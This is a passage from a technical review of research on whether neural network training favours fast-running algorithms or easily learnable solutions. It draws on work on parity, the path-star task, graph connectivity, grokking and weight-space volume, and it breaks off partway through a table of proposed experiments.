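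When the target is h₁, the signal for each of the three weights depends on the product of the other two. Random starting weights are typically about 1/√d in size, so this product is about 1/d, or 0.01 for 100 bits. This weak signal produces the long plateau that Barak and colleagues saw on sparse parity. The 2022 paper proves that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn h₂ but not h₁.

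In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extended this comparison with a measure called the leap. Suppose the target is written as a sum of products of bits, and the products are added one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces, when the products are added in the order that makes this number as small as possible. The researchers conjecture that, with one new example per step, a target with leap k takes on the order of d^max(k−1, 1) steps to learn. The table applies this formula, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

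| Target | Leap | Steps for 100 bits | Steps for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 million | 1 billion |

They proved a version of the conjecture for some functions of Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks and a simplified form of training. They also trained a network on the sum of four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 input bits. The error fell in steps separated by long plateaus as the network learned the products from shortest to longest.

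The scaling depends on the inputs and the training method. Parity is easier to learn when the input bits are biased. More generally, *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) finds that most functions of a few bits have a leap of one when the inputs have random biases. For a related problem with Gaussian inputs, *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes how reusing examples or changing the loss can make learning faster than this kind of scaling implies.

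In this comparison, the function that takes less computation is harder to learn. Computing h₁ takes two multiplications and has a serial depth of two. Computing h₂ takes the same multiplications plus two additions and has a serial depth of three. The comparison does not rule out a preference for faster solutions, because h₁ and h₂ are different targets, not two solutions to the same task.

### Learning order inside a transformer

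In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) studied how a transformer with one attention head learns to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol, which the training labels do not identify. The attention weights determine how much each symbol in the string contributes to an average, and the output weights give each symbol a score. The exact solution puts nearly all the attention on the target symbol wherever it occurs.

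Gradient descent learned the output weights first. While attention still treated all symbols equally, the network could respond only to the fraction of symbols that were the target. One target symbol makes up half of a two-symbol string but only 1% of a 100-symbol string, so this early heuristic can miss the target in long strings.

The output weights have to be trained first. While every symbol has the same score, moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the average, so the attention weights receive no gradient. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that a single update to the attention weights, followed by any amount of training on the output weights, cannot learn the task for every possible target. It is enough to update the output weights once, then the attention weights once, and then train the output weights further. The early heuristic and the exact solution use the same layers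 and take the same time to run, so runtime cannot explain why training finds the heuristic first.

The amount of computation a solution needs is harder to rule out as the explanation for an earlier finding they cite. Transformers learned which tokens usually follow one another before they learned induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads normally need two attention layers, while predicting from the frequencies of token pairs needs none. The early solution was simpler and also needed less computation, so we can't tell from the order alone which property mattered.

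### The path-star task

A model can also learn an easy rule that gives most of an answer but fail to learn the decisive part. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length lead away from a central start node. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. The node labels change in every example.

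For example, suppose the edges are 8→3, 5→6, 1→8, 6→2, 5→1 and 2→9, the start is 5 and the goal is 3. The correct path is 5, 1, 8, 3. The only decision is whether to go from 5 to 1 or 6. A model can choose correctly by working backwards from the goal, since 8 leads to 3 and 1 leads to 8.

During training, teacher forcing gives the model the correct path so far. To predict 8, the model only has to find the edge that starts at 1 and copy the node at the other end. The same lookup gives 3 after 8, but it cannot determine the first node after the start node, 5, because two edges leave 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

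The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, the models found the right path only about 1/d of the time, which is chance. Given a randomly chosen first node, they almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The models had learned to look up each next node but were guessing the first one.

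Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the later nodes could have helped teach the backward search, because they are steps on the same path. Once the model can predict them by copying, they provide almost no gradient. The model then has to learn the whole backward chain from the first node's label, which is the search problem that makes long chains hard to learn. This differs from ordinary gradient starvation because the error on the first node does not shrink. With two arms, the loss on that node stays near ln 2 (about 0.69). The model lacks labels that would reward it for learning part of the search.

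Reversing the answer gives each step its own label. When the researchers trained models to write the path from the goal back to the start, each node took a single lookup to find, and even small models trained from scratch learned the task. With these labels, training easily found a sequential algorithm that the models carried out across written tokens.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct path during training, so the models could not copy it. Most models then failed to fit even the training data. Models did succeed on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the nodes closest to the goal first.

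### Does copying cause the failure?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained models to predict only the first node, which left nothing to copy. All 11 runs still failed at each graph size, from two to five arms. So copying does not directly prevent the model from learning the first node. It can still interfere indirectly by using up the supervision in the later labels. Bachmann and Nagarajan have clarified that this is what they meant.

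Training on easier versions of the question can replace the lost supervision. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) sometimes named a node partway along the arm as the goal. If the goal is two steps from the start, the model can find the first node with a single backward lookup. Small GPT-style models then learned the original task on small graphs, even though copying was still possible. Training on arms of different lengths also worked. These examples work rather like the lower terms of a staircase, because each provides supervision for a shorter part of the search. None of the methods worked reliably on larger graphs.

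Frydenlund also had models list each arm's first node next to its end node before writing the path. The models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could identify the first nodes and the end nodes, and put one of the two sets in order, but could not match each first node with the end node of its own arm. Matching them doesn't require choosing an arm, so the difficulty seems to be following a chain of edges within a single pass rather than planning.

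Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed only the training objective. On graphs with two arms and five-node paths, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. Models trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples. After training, both kinds of model generated output the same way, one token at a time, without using the extra prediction.

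The researchers explain this with a simplified two-layer transformer and a three-node path. In this setup, the extra target is the goal itself, which trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the node before the goal. With next-token prediction alone, the two layers have to learn these steps from a single signal that mixes them together.

They also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every step and the model cannot find the next node by copying. Next-token training began to work, and its accuracy improved with more data. Training the model to predict an extra token still worked better in most settings, so its benefit does not come only from removing the opportunity to copy.

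### Is the early solution also the cheap one?

In the path-star task, copying is simple, is learned early and takes little compute. It needs one lookup, while the number of layers in Frydenlund's 2024 constructions for the full search grows with the length of the arm, or with the logarithm of that length if extra storage is available. On its own, the failure to learn the full search could therefore look like a preference for solutions that run fast.

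However, copying cannot predict the first node, so it is not a complete alternative to the backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fitted their training set by memorising the first nodes. When Frydenlund used new graphs throughout training, ordinary models stayed at chance, although a correct search would have lowered their loss. Huang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for the learnability explanation, because their extra training target made the search learnable without reducing the computation needed to run it.

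A different version of the path-star task separates simplicity from speed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had a transformer memorise the graph in its weights instead of reading a new one in each example. The transformer learned a map-like arrangement of the nodes, which makes path-finding faster. The researchers argue that this arrangement is no simpler than a lookup table of edges and can be harder to find.

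Although this looks more like a speed preference than anything in the original task, the same kind of arrangement appeared when the researchers trained models only to memorise edges, a task with no long path to speed up. In a simpler model, they found that it arises because cross-entropy training tends to emphasise broad patterns in the graph. They have not explained why it appears in full transformers, so it remains a puzzle for any account in which training finds the easiest solution first.

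## When does an early heuristic give way to an exact algorithm?

Most models trained on the path-star task learned to copy early and never learned to search. On other tasks, the network replaces its first solution later in training. These cases help show whether running time determines which solution the network keeps.

### Connected and unconnected nodes

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict, from a table of a graph's edges, whether a path joins each pair of nodes. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge was present with probability 8%. After training on a billion of these graphs, each seen once, a two-layer transformer got every pair right in almost every new random graph. But it got almost no graphs entirely right when they consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes.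 It also failed on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques, in which every node has an edge to every other node in its clique.

The network had enough layers to handle the chains. Suppose each node starts with a list of the nodes it can reach in one step. If two nodes' lists overlap, the nodes are at most two steps apart. Attention can detect the overlap and copy one node's list to the other, so after one layer each node has a list of everything within three steps. A second layer triples the reach to nine steps, the longest path in a chain of ten nodes. L layers can cover distances up to 3^L.

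This is a parallel shortcut. A sequential search that followed the edges outward one per layer would need nine layers. The experiment therefore compares a shortcut with a heuristic and cannot show whether training would ever produce the sequential search.

Ye and colleagues proved the limit of 3^L for a simplified design called a disentangled transformer, in which each layer stores its output beside the earlier ones instead of adding to them. Their proof that no network can exceed the limit assumes that no weight is negative. Their trained networks could have negative weights, but the two-layer ones were still reliable only for pairs within 9 steps, and the three-layer ones only for pairs within 27.

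The researchers separated the simplified network's weights into two channels. The algorithmic channel passes information only between nodes that share neighbours and carries out the tripling method. The heuristic channel ignores where the edges go and multiplies the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours). Nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component of a random graph, so a high product is a fair sign that a path joins them. The rule fails on two cliques, where every node has nine neighbours but cannot reach half of the graph.

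Both channels grow at first. The slope of the loss with respect to the heuristic channel is proportional to the average, over the training graphs, of

Σ_unconnected Dᵢⱼ − Σ_connected Dᵢⱼ·(1 − φᵢⱼ)/φᵢⱼ

Here Dᵢⱼ is how much strengthening the channel raises the score of the pair i and j, and φᵢⱼ is the probability the network currently gives to a path between them. A positive slope shrinks the channel. Early in training, φ is low even for connected pairs. At φ = 0.1, a connected pair has nine times the weight of an unconnected one, so the heuristic grows. By φ = 0.99, a connected pair has about a hundredth of the weight of an unconnected one, and false positives on unconnected pairs start to shrink the channel. In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs, both channels grew together for about 200 of 10,000 steps.

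Graphs with paths longer than 3^L upset this balance. The algorithmic channel cannot detect such paths, so φ stays low for the nodes at their ends, and those pairs keep strengthening the heuristic. Ye and colleagues therefore removed these graphs from the training data. In the one-layer network, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights (measured by squared size) rose to nearly 100%. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on graphs with no connected pair more than nine steps apart could handle the two chains, and it also did better on the two cliques. A few graphs beyond the limit did little harm. The simplified network's predictions on chains stayed perfect as long as the algorithmic channel's share was above roughly 90%.

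Removing the long paths from the training data is not always enough, because the data must also include paths as long as the network can handle. A one-layer network can cover three steps, but it generalised poorly when its training graphs had no connected pair more than two steps apart. This may be why adding layers to the original transformer didn't help. Three layers raise the limit to 27 steps, but no path in a 20-node graph is longer than 19, so the training data could not include paths that long.

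The proof that the heuristic disappears assumes that the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones, which comes close to assuming the result. The experiments are stronger evidence that the data determine whether the heuristic disappears.

Changing the data did not change the architecture or the arithmetic in each pass, so runtime cost cannot explain why the result changed. Multiplying degrees also takes fewer dependent steps than tripling the reach twice, so a preference for low serial depth would have pushed the network towards the heuristic in both runs. The network may still have such a preference, but if so, it was too weak to outweigh the mistakes the heuristic makes on the restricted data.

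The labels in Ye and colleagues' training data may also have made the algorithm easier to find. They cover every pair of nodes in the graph, including pairs one or two steps apart, so each graph provides easy examples as well as hard ones. Abbe and colleagues' transformers struggled to tell one ring of nodes from two when the only label concerned a distant pair.

### Memorising first, generalising later

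In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, and a general solution replaces the memorisation much later. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies this in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The network trains on only some of the 12,769 possible input pairs.

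Varma and colleagues propose that the network contains two competing circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the training examples, and the other computes the remainder for any pair of numbers. Both can reach perfect training accuracy, but cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network's scores for the right answers (its logits) grow. Larger logits normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Together, the loss and weight decay favour the circuit that produces larger logits for a given size of weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

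Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights of length 10 to produce a certain logit, and the general circuit needs weights of length 6. The weight-decay penalty is proportional to half the squared length, which is 50 for the first circuit and 18 for the second. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

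Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one, since otherwise there would be no period of memorisation to replace. Varma and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with both circuits as fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength. The error on new examples never fell when they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, and it fell immediately when they let both circuits grow equally fast.

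The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while a general circuit already handles new examples and stays equally efficient. There should therefore be a critical training-set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Separate measurements of the two kinds of circuit, using networks trained on random labels for memorisation, showed the expected trends.

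They then tested two predictions about what happens near the critical size:

- A network that has already learned the general solution should go back to memorising if its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every sum until they were perfect, then continued training on a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. The strength of the weight decay hardly affected this threshold, as the theory predicts.
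- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended this way, with middling accuracy on new sums. One reached 83%.

The return to memorisation, which the researchers call ungrokking, suggests that runtime cost does not determine which circuit a network keeps. Removing training examples makes the network switch circuits without changing how long either one takes to run. The switch also shows that a solution does not survive simply because the network learned it first, since memorisation replaced a general circuit that was already in place. "Efficiency" in this theory means output per unit of weight size, so the result does not support the idea that training favours fast algorithms.

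The theory's main weakness is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency with an effect similar to weight decay's. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay, while their weights grew throughout training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar results and concludes that shrinking weights are neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

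Efficiency can improve even as the weights grow, if the logits grow faster. But without weight decay, the theory does not clearly explain why that improvement should matter. The theory has better support when weight decay is present. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) examined 20 runs, 14 of which had a delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the weights were smaller when the network generalised than when it had finished memorising. Networks whose weights shrank faster grokked sooner, though the size of the weights at the end of memorisation did not predict when grokking would happen.

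Architecture seems to matter less than these pressures. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) attributes most of the apparent difference between transformers and simpler networks to the optimiser and regularisation. It also found that the effect of adding layers had no consistent direction.

### A lookup table and a map

A general solution has an obvious advantage over memorisation when there is a pattern to learn. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a similar replacement in a task with no pattern, where the network had to memorise the edges of a graph.

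A network can store the edges as a lookup table. Each node u has an arbitrary list of numbers Φ(u) as its label, and a matrix W records which labels belong to neighbours. The score for v being next to u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). Alternatively, the network can give similar lists to nodes that are close together in the graph. The score is then Φ(u)·Φ(v), which is high when the two lists point in similar directions. The researchers call this geometric memory.

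The map makes the path-star task easy for these models because it gives all the nodes on an arm similar positions. The network can then pick the neighbour of the central node that best matches the end node, instead of tracing the arm back from its end one edge at a time, as it would have to with a lookup table.

Transformers learned to predict the first step of a path on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with arms of six to ten steps. Their training data included every edge, but the path-finding examples gave only the first step and covered only 75% of the arms. On the remaining arms, the best models chose the right first step every time.

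The speed was a by-product, since the map also forms in models trained only on edges. The researchers could then train these models on the first step alone, and the models did well on arms whose paths were not in the training data.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several other explanations, and none of them worked:

- The network might lack room for a lookup table. But when the researchers froze the node lists at their random starting values, the same small models stored every edge in a table. The map also formed in wide models without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so these pressures were not necessary.
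- A lookup table might be harder for gradient descent to find. In wide models trained on tiny graphs, the table took only two steps to form, while the map took about 100.
- The map might be the more compact solution. In a path-star graph, though, there are almost as many edges as nodes, and each edge is an arbitrary fact. An informal proof puts the cost of a table at between one and two times the cost of a map, whether measured in bits or in the size of the weights.

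The size comparison also makes the map hard to explain with Varma and colleagues' theory. In modular addition, memorisation becomes steadily less efficient as the number of examples grows, so the general circuit gains a large advantage. Here, that advantage is at most a factor of two, and sometimes there is none.

The researchers traced the map to broad patterns in the graph using a simpler model, which has only the node lists and no layers between them. Its lists line up with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, whose values vary gradually from one node to the next. These patterns also dominate when one follows many edges in succession, so a model that has seen only single edges can acquire information about long paths. But the simpler model cannot store a lookup table, so it does not explain why a transformer moves from the table to the map. The transformers' maps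 were less tidy than the simpler model's, perhaps because part of the table survives.

The solution that was easier to find did not last here, but learnability still affects what the model can learn next. When the researchers froze the node lists so that the model could not form a map, it failed to learn the path-finding task.

### Does early training decide the outcome?

The post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, the circuits a network learns early shape the final model, and these circuits can differ between runs. When it is low, different runs reach nearly the same solution, and later circuits often replace earlier ones.

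The post's reasons to expect high path dependence include two familiar from parity and the path-star task: early features can remove the gradient that later ones need, and a long sequential procedure is hard to build if its parts are useless on their own. One of its reasons to expect low path dependence is grokking.

The connectivity results mostly suggest low path dependence. Ye and colleagues could not prove that training settles on a single final set of weights, but they did prove that the heuristic channel is zero at every point where training could settle, provided the penalty on it outweighs the reward. In that case, none of the heuristic the network used early on remains once training settles.

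The switch is less uniform in grokking. The training set determines which circuit has the advantage, but Varma and colleagues found that efficiency varied considerably between runs with different random starting weights. They suspect that the general circuit has many versions and that the starting weights determine which one gradient descent finds. The switch can also take so long that the early solution is still there when training ends. Some of their runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

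In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to otherwise identical training runs. During an early chaotic phase, even extremely small changes reliably led to different final weights, but the effect faded quickly as training went on. Two networks can look different only because their hidden units are in a different order, so the researchers also compared them after matching their units. Their measurements do not identify which algorithm each network used, and two networks with very different weights could still solve a task the same way.

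The evidence from language models is also mixed. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the results of fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, varied substantially with the starting weights and data order. Repeated training runs of the Pythia models were broadly similar, with a few outliers. In comments on the path-dependence post, one reader noted that induction heads form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Another pointed to evidence that early training can make a model less able to learn from later data. Others argued that path dependence probably varies between training methods, so it makes little sense to ask whether neural networks in general have it.

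The clearest example among sequential tasks comes from Li and colleagues' shuffling experiments, where changing only the order of the training data could change which of two accurate parallel algorithms a network learned. The algorithms had similar depth, so neither the loss nor a preference for speed put much pressure on the network to switch from the one it had learned. In the connectivity task, by contrast, the heuristic kept producing errors that training could correct. Early training may therefore matter most when two solutions are about equally accurate and fast.

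This affects alignment proposals that rely on a speed prior. The post argues that high path dependence would make one almost impossible to build, because some solutions are so much easier to find than others that their running time would hardly matter. Low path dependence would make a speed prior more feasible, but developers could learn less from inspecting a half-trained model, since later training might replace the circuits they had checked.

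## Does the bias come from gradient descent or from the architecture?

If the path of training matters little, which solution a network learns may depend mainly on how many weight settings implement each solution. Suppose that among a billion randomly drawn networks, 900 fit the training data with a shortcut and 100 fit it with a sequential algorithm. A training method that picked one of these 1,000 at random would produce the shortcut nine times out of ten. This would happen even if training did not favor fast computation and had no difficulty finding the sequential algorithm.

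This is called the volume explanation, after the volume of weight space that each solution fills. A shortcut might fill more volume because fewer layers have to be exactly right. But the remaining layers must pass the result on unchanged, which also restricts their weights, so this argument does not settle whether shortcuts fill more volume.

Researchers test whether the bias comes from gradient descent by drawing weights at random, keeping the networks that fit the training data, and comparing the functions those networks compute with the ones gradient descent finds. If the two groups match, the bias was there before training, but if they differ, gradient descent adds some bias.

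### Guess and check

In *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran this test on LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly. The task was to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs, learning from 2 to 32 examples. LeNet is large enough that it can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly drawn networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD.

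That comparison grouped networks by their training loss, calculated after rescaling the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the grouping, because most of the random networks had high losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the original experiment's starting weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. When it started from weights of a standard size, its accuracy rose to 96.3%. Large starting weights produce large logits, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and learning practically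 stops. The size of the weights makes no difference to guess and check, because scaling up a layer of LeNet scales the network's outputs without changing which class has the highest score.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks fitted the training images perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The functions that generalise best therefore fill only a small part of the fitting volume, and gradient descent moves towards them. The trained networks left a wider margin between the training images and the boundary separating the classes. Gradient descent is thus biased in where it places the boundary, but LeNet performs the same number of steps wherever the boundary lies.

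Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but not when their weights were drawn at random. Adding layers made the random networks generalise worse and either hurt the trained ones or made no difference, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images.

Depth can also have the opposite effect. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. It proved that guess and check becomes no better than chance as these networks get wider, but becomes perfect as they get deeper if they have linear layers and normalised weights. The depth result fits Huh and colleagues' conjecture that low-rank solutions fill more of the weight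 space in deeper networks. In the experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth.

Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets. A network that labelled images by coin flips would fit 16 images about once in 65,536 draws and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. For 10,000 images, the chance is about one in 10³⁰¹⁰.

### Estimating volume without drawing weights

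Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoided this limit by estimating the probabilities. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f, and P(S) the probability that they fit the training set S. Among random networks that fit S, a function f that is consistent with S then has probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Since P(S) is the same for every such function, a function with ten times the volume is ten times as likely. The estimates of these probabilities come from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that exactly describes the outputs of a random network in the limit of infinite width.

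Their main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions. They trained a million networks with SGD and took a million samples from the Gaussian process.

SGD and the Gaussian process agreed very closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for a given function were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The researchers also found a strong correlation for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a reasonable one for an LSTM on 45,000 film reviews, and a fairly good one on a small set of ionosphere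 measurements. They conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias, and that the optimiser and its settings make smaller differences.

Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. Their own comparison randomly sampled actual networks, but used only 16 training images. Gradient descent may therefore matter more when there are few examples, or the approximation may hide some of gradient descent's effect.

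### What untrained networks compute

Random weights can also reveal an architecture's bias without any training data. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights and recorded their outputs on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways: how well it compresses, how high the order is of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how quickly it oscillates. For the last of these, they averaged the frequencies k in the pattern, weighted by their strengths a_k:

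C = Σ a_k·k / Σ a_k

Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions by these measures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections and layer normalisation lowered complexity, multiplying activations together raised it, and width had no effect. The researchers also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice, and Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check result no longer held when this network replaced the usual one.

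The same preferences affected what trained networks learned. In one task, the label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of integers by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three versions but generalised only on the easiest. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three, once the researchers had tuned a constant that scales the input to each unit. The tuning did not change the number of layers, so it had little to do with running time. The ReLU networks' failure to generalise also differs from the failure on parity with unlimited fresh examples, where gradient descent never fits the data.

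In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) optimised the activation function as well as the weights. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. In image classification, a search starting from ReLU ended close to GELU, a common smooth variant, and accuracy barely changed. When the network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, the learned activation functions helped considerably, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On some tasks that normally show grokking, a learned activation function removed the delay before generalisation, so the delay depends partly on how well the architecture suits the task.

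Transformers seem to inherit these biases from their components. *Neural Redshift* also describes tests on GPT-2 with random weights. Starting from a single token, the untrained model generated 100 tokens by always choosing the likeliest next one. Across 1,000 such sequences, the output was fairly compressible on average. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. However, both short and long computations can produce repetitive sequences.

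### Sensitivity and sharpness

Sensitivity is a useful measure of complexity for functions of bits. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. The table compares parity with majority, which outputs 1 if at least three of five bits are ones.

| Ones in the string | Number of strings | Flips that change parity | Flips that change majority |
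|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

On five-bit inputs, parity has an average sensitivity of 5, the highest possible. Majority has an average sensitivity of about 1.9, because the 20 strings with two or three ones contribute 60 sensitive bits, which are averaged over all 32 strings. If each output is chosen by a coin flip, the expected average sensitivity is 2.5, so parity is more sensitive than a typical random function.

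High sensitivity can leave little room for error in the weights. In the counting transformer, attention passes on the fraction of bits that are ones. For 100 bits, one extra 1 changes this fraction by only 0.01, yet the feedforward network must reverse its parity answer with each such change. If the weight that scales the fraction is 1% too large, a string with 60 ones is read as having 60.6. The nearest whole number is 61, so the parity is wrong, while the majority is unaffected. To get the parity right for every count up to 100, the scale must be accurate to within about 0.5%, and doubling the length of the string halves this tolerance.

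Such a solution is sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights make the loss much worse. A flat solution tolerates these changes, so it tends to fill more volume in weight space. Flat solutions also tend to generalise better, a pattern that *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes as fairly robust despite counterexamples.

Sharpness depends on the algorithm as well as the function. The running-bit algorithm combines only two values at each step, and if every layer rounds its result to 0 or 1, the rounding removes a 1% error. But a transformer would still have to attend precisely to the right symbol, and many more layers would have to be correct. So it is not obvious whether counting or the running bit takes up more of the weight space.

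### Functions, algorithms and running time

The sampling experiments do not answer that question either, because they compare functions rather than the algorithms that compute them. Counting and the running bit give the same output on every string, so they have the same sensitivity, frequencies and compressibility, and Mingard and colleagues' method would record them as a single function. These results can therefore help explain why a network learns a heuristic instead of an exact algorithm, but not why it learns one exact algorithm instead of another.

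None of the complexity measures is a measure of running time. A network can compute both majority and parity by counting the ones and then applying a feedforward layer to the total, so the two have similar serial depth despite their very different sensitivities.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper, comes closer to comparing algorithms. It considers a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are chosen uniformly at random from those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the target, the paper proves that the random network's error rate is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, which together fill a far larger volume of weight space than the networks that fit the examples but generalise badly.

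A network with 101 hidden units can compute the parity of 100 bits, so by this theorem a somewhat larger random network that fitted enough examples would almost certainly compute it on nearly all new strings. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Gradient descent still fails on this task, even with unlimited examples, so the reason can't be that networks computing parity take up too little of the volume of weights that fit the examples. But drawing random weights until some fitted would take an impossible number of guesses, and Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could feasibly run such a learner.

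Their bound may also put deep algorithms at a disadvantage. It includes a factor of d because small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deep solution may need more precise weights. In the detailed form of the bound, the factor is d + 2, which is 3 for the counting network and 102 for a running bit that takes one layer per symbol. Both networks need a width of roughly 100, since each layer of the running-bit network must carry the symbols not yet used. The bound is therefore about 34 times weaker for the running bit. Most of this difference disappears if the algorithm keeps errors from growing, for example by rounding at every layer. These are upper bounds on error, so they do not measure the volume that either algorithm fills.

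To test the learnability explanation, we would compare trained networks with randomly drawn networks that fit the same data, using an architecture that can implement both the shortcut and the sequential algorithm. If the random networks used the shortcut as often as the trained ones, volume would be enough to explain the result, without supposing that gradient descent has trouble finding the sequential algorithm. If most of the random networks used the sequential algorithm while the trained ones used the shortcut, the cause would have to be how gradient descent searches, not volume. That would favour learnability but would not rule out a speed preference.

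Even if the two matched perfectly, the bias could still be related to speed. Shortcuts might fill more of the volume of weight space because they need fewer layers to be correct. The architecture would then have much the same effect as a speed prior, but shortcuts would have the advantage because they leave more weights free. An algorithm that ran for many steps by reusing the same few weights, as a recurrent network does, would not have the same disadvantage.

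## Which experiments would separate runtime cost from learnability?

Comparing trained networks with randomly drawn ones can test the volume explanation, but it cannot distinguish a speed preference from a learnability problem, because either would make trained networks use the shortcut more often than random networks that fit the same data. To separate them, researchers have to make the slow algorithm easy to reach and then see whether ordinary training still moves away from it.

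The table gives each explanation's predictions for six interventions on a task that a parallel shortcut and a sequential algorithm can both solve exactly. Each column assumes that only one explanation is true.

| Intervention | Speed preference | Learnability | Too few layers | Weight-space volume | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add layers until both algorithms fit | Shortcut | Shortcut | Sequential algorithm appears | Whichever fills more volume at the new depth | No change while the data stay the same |
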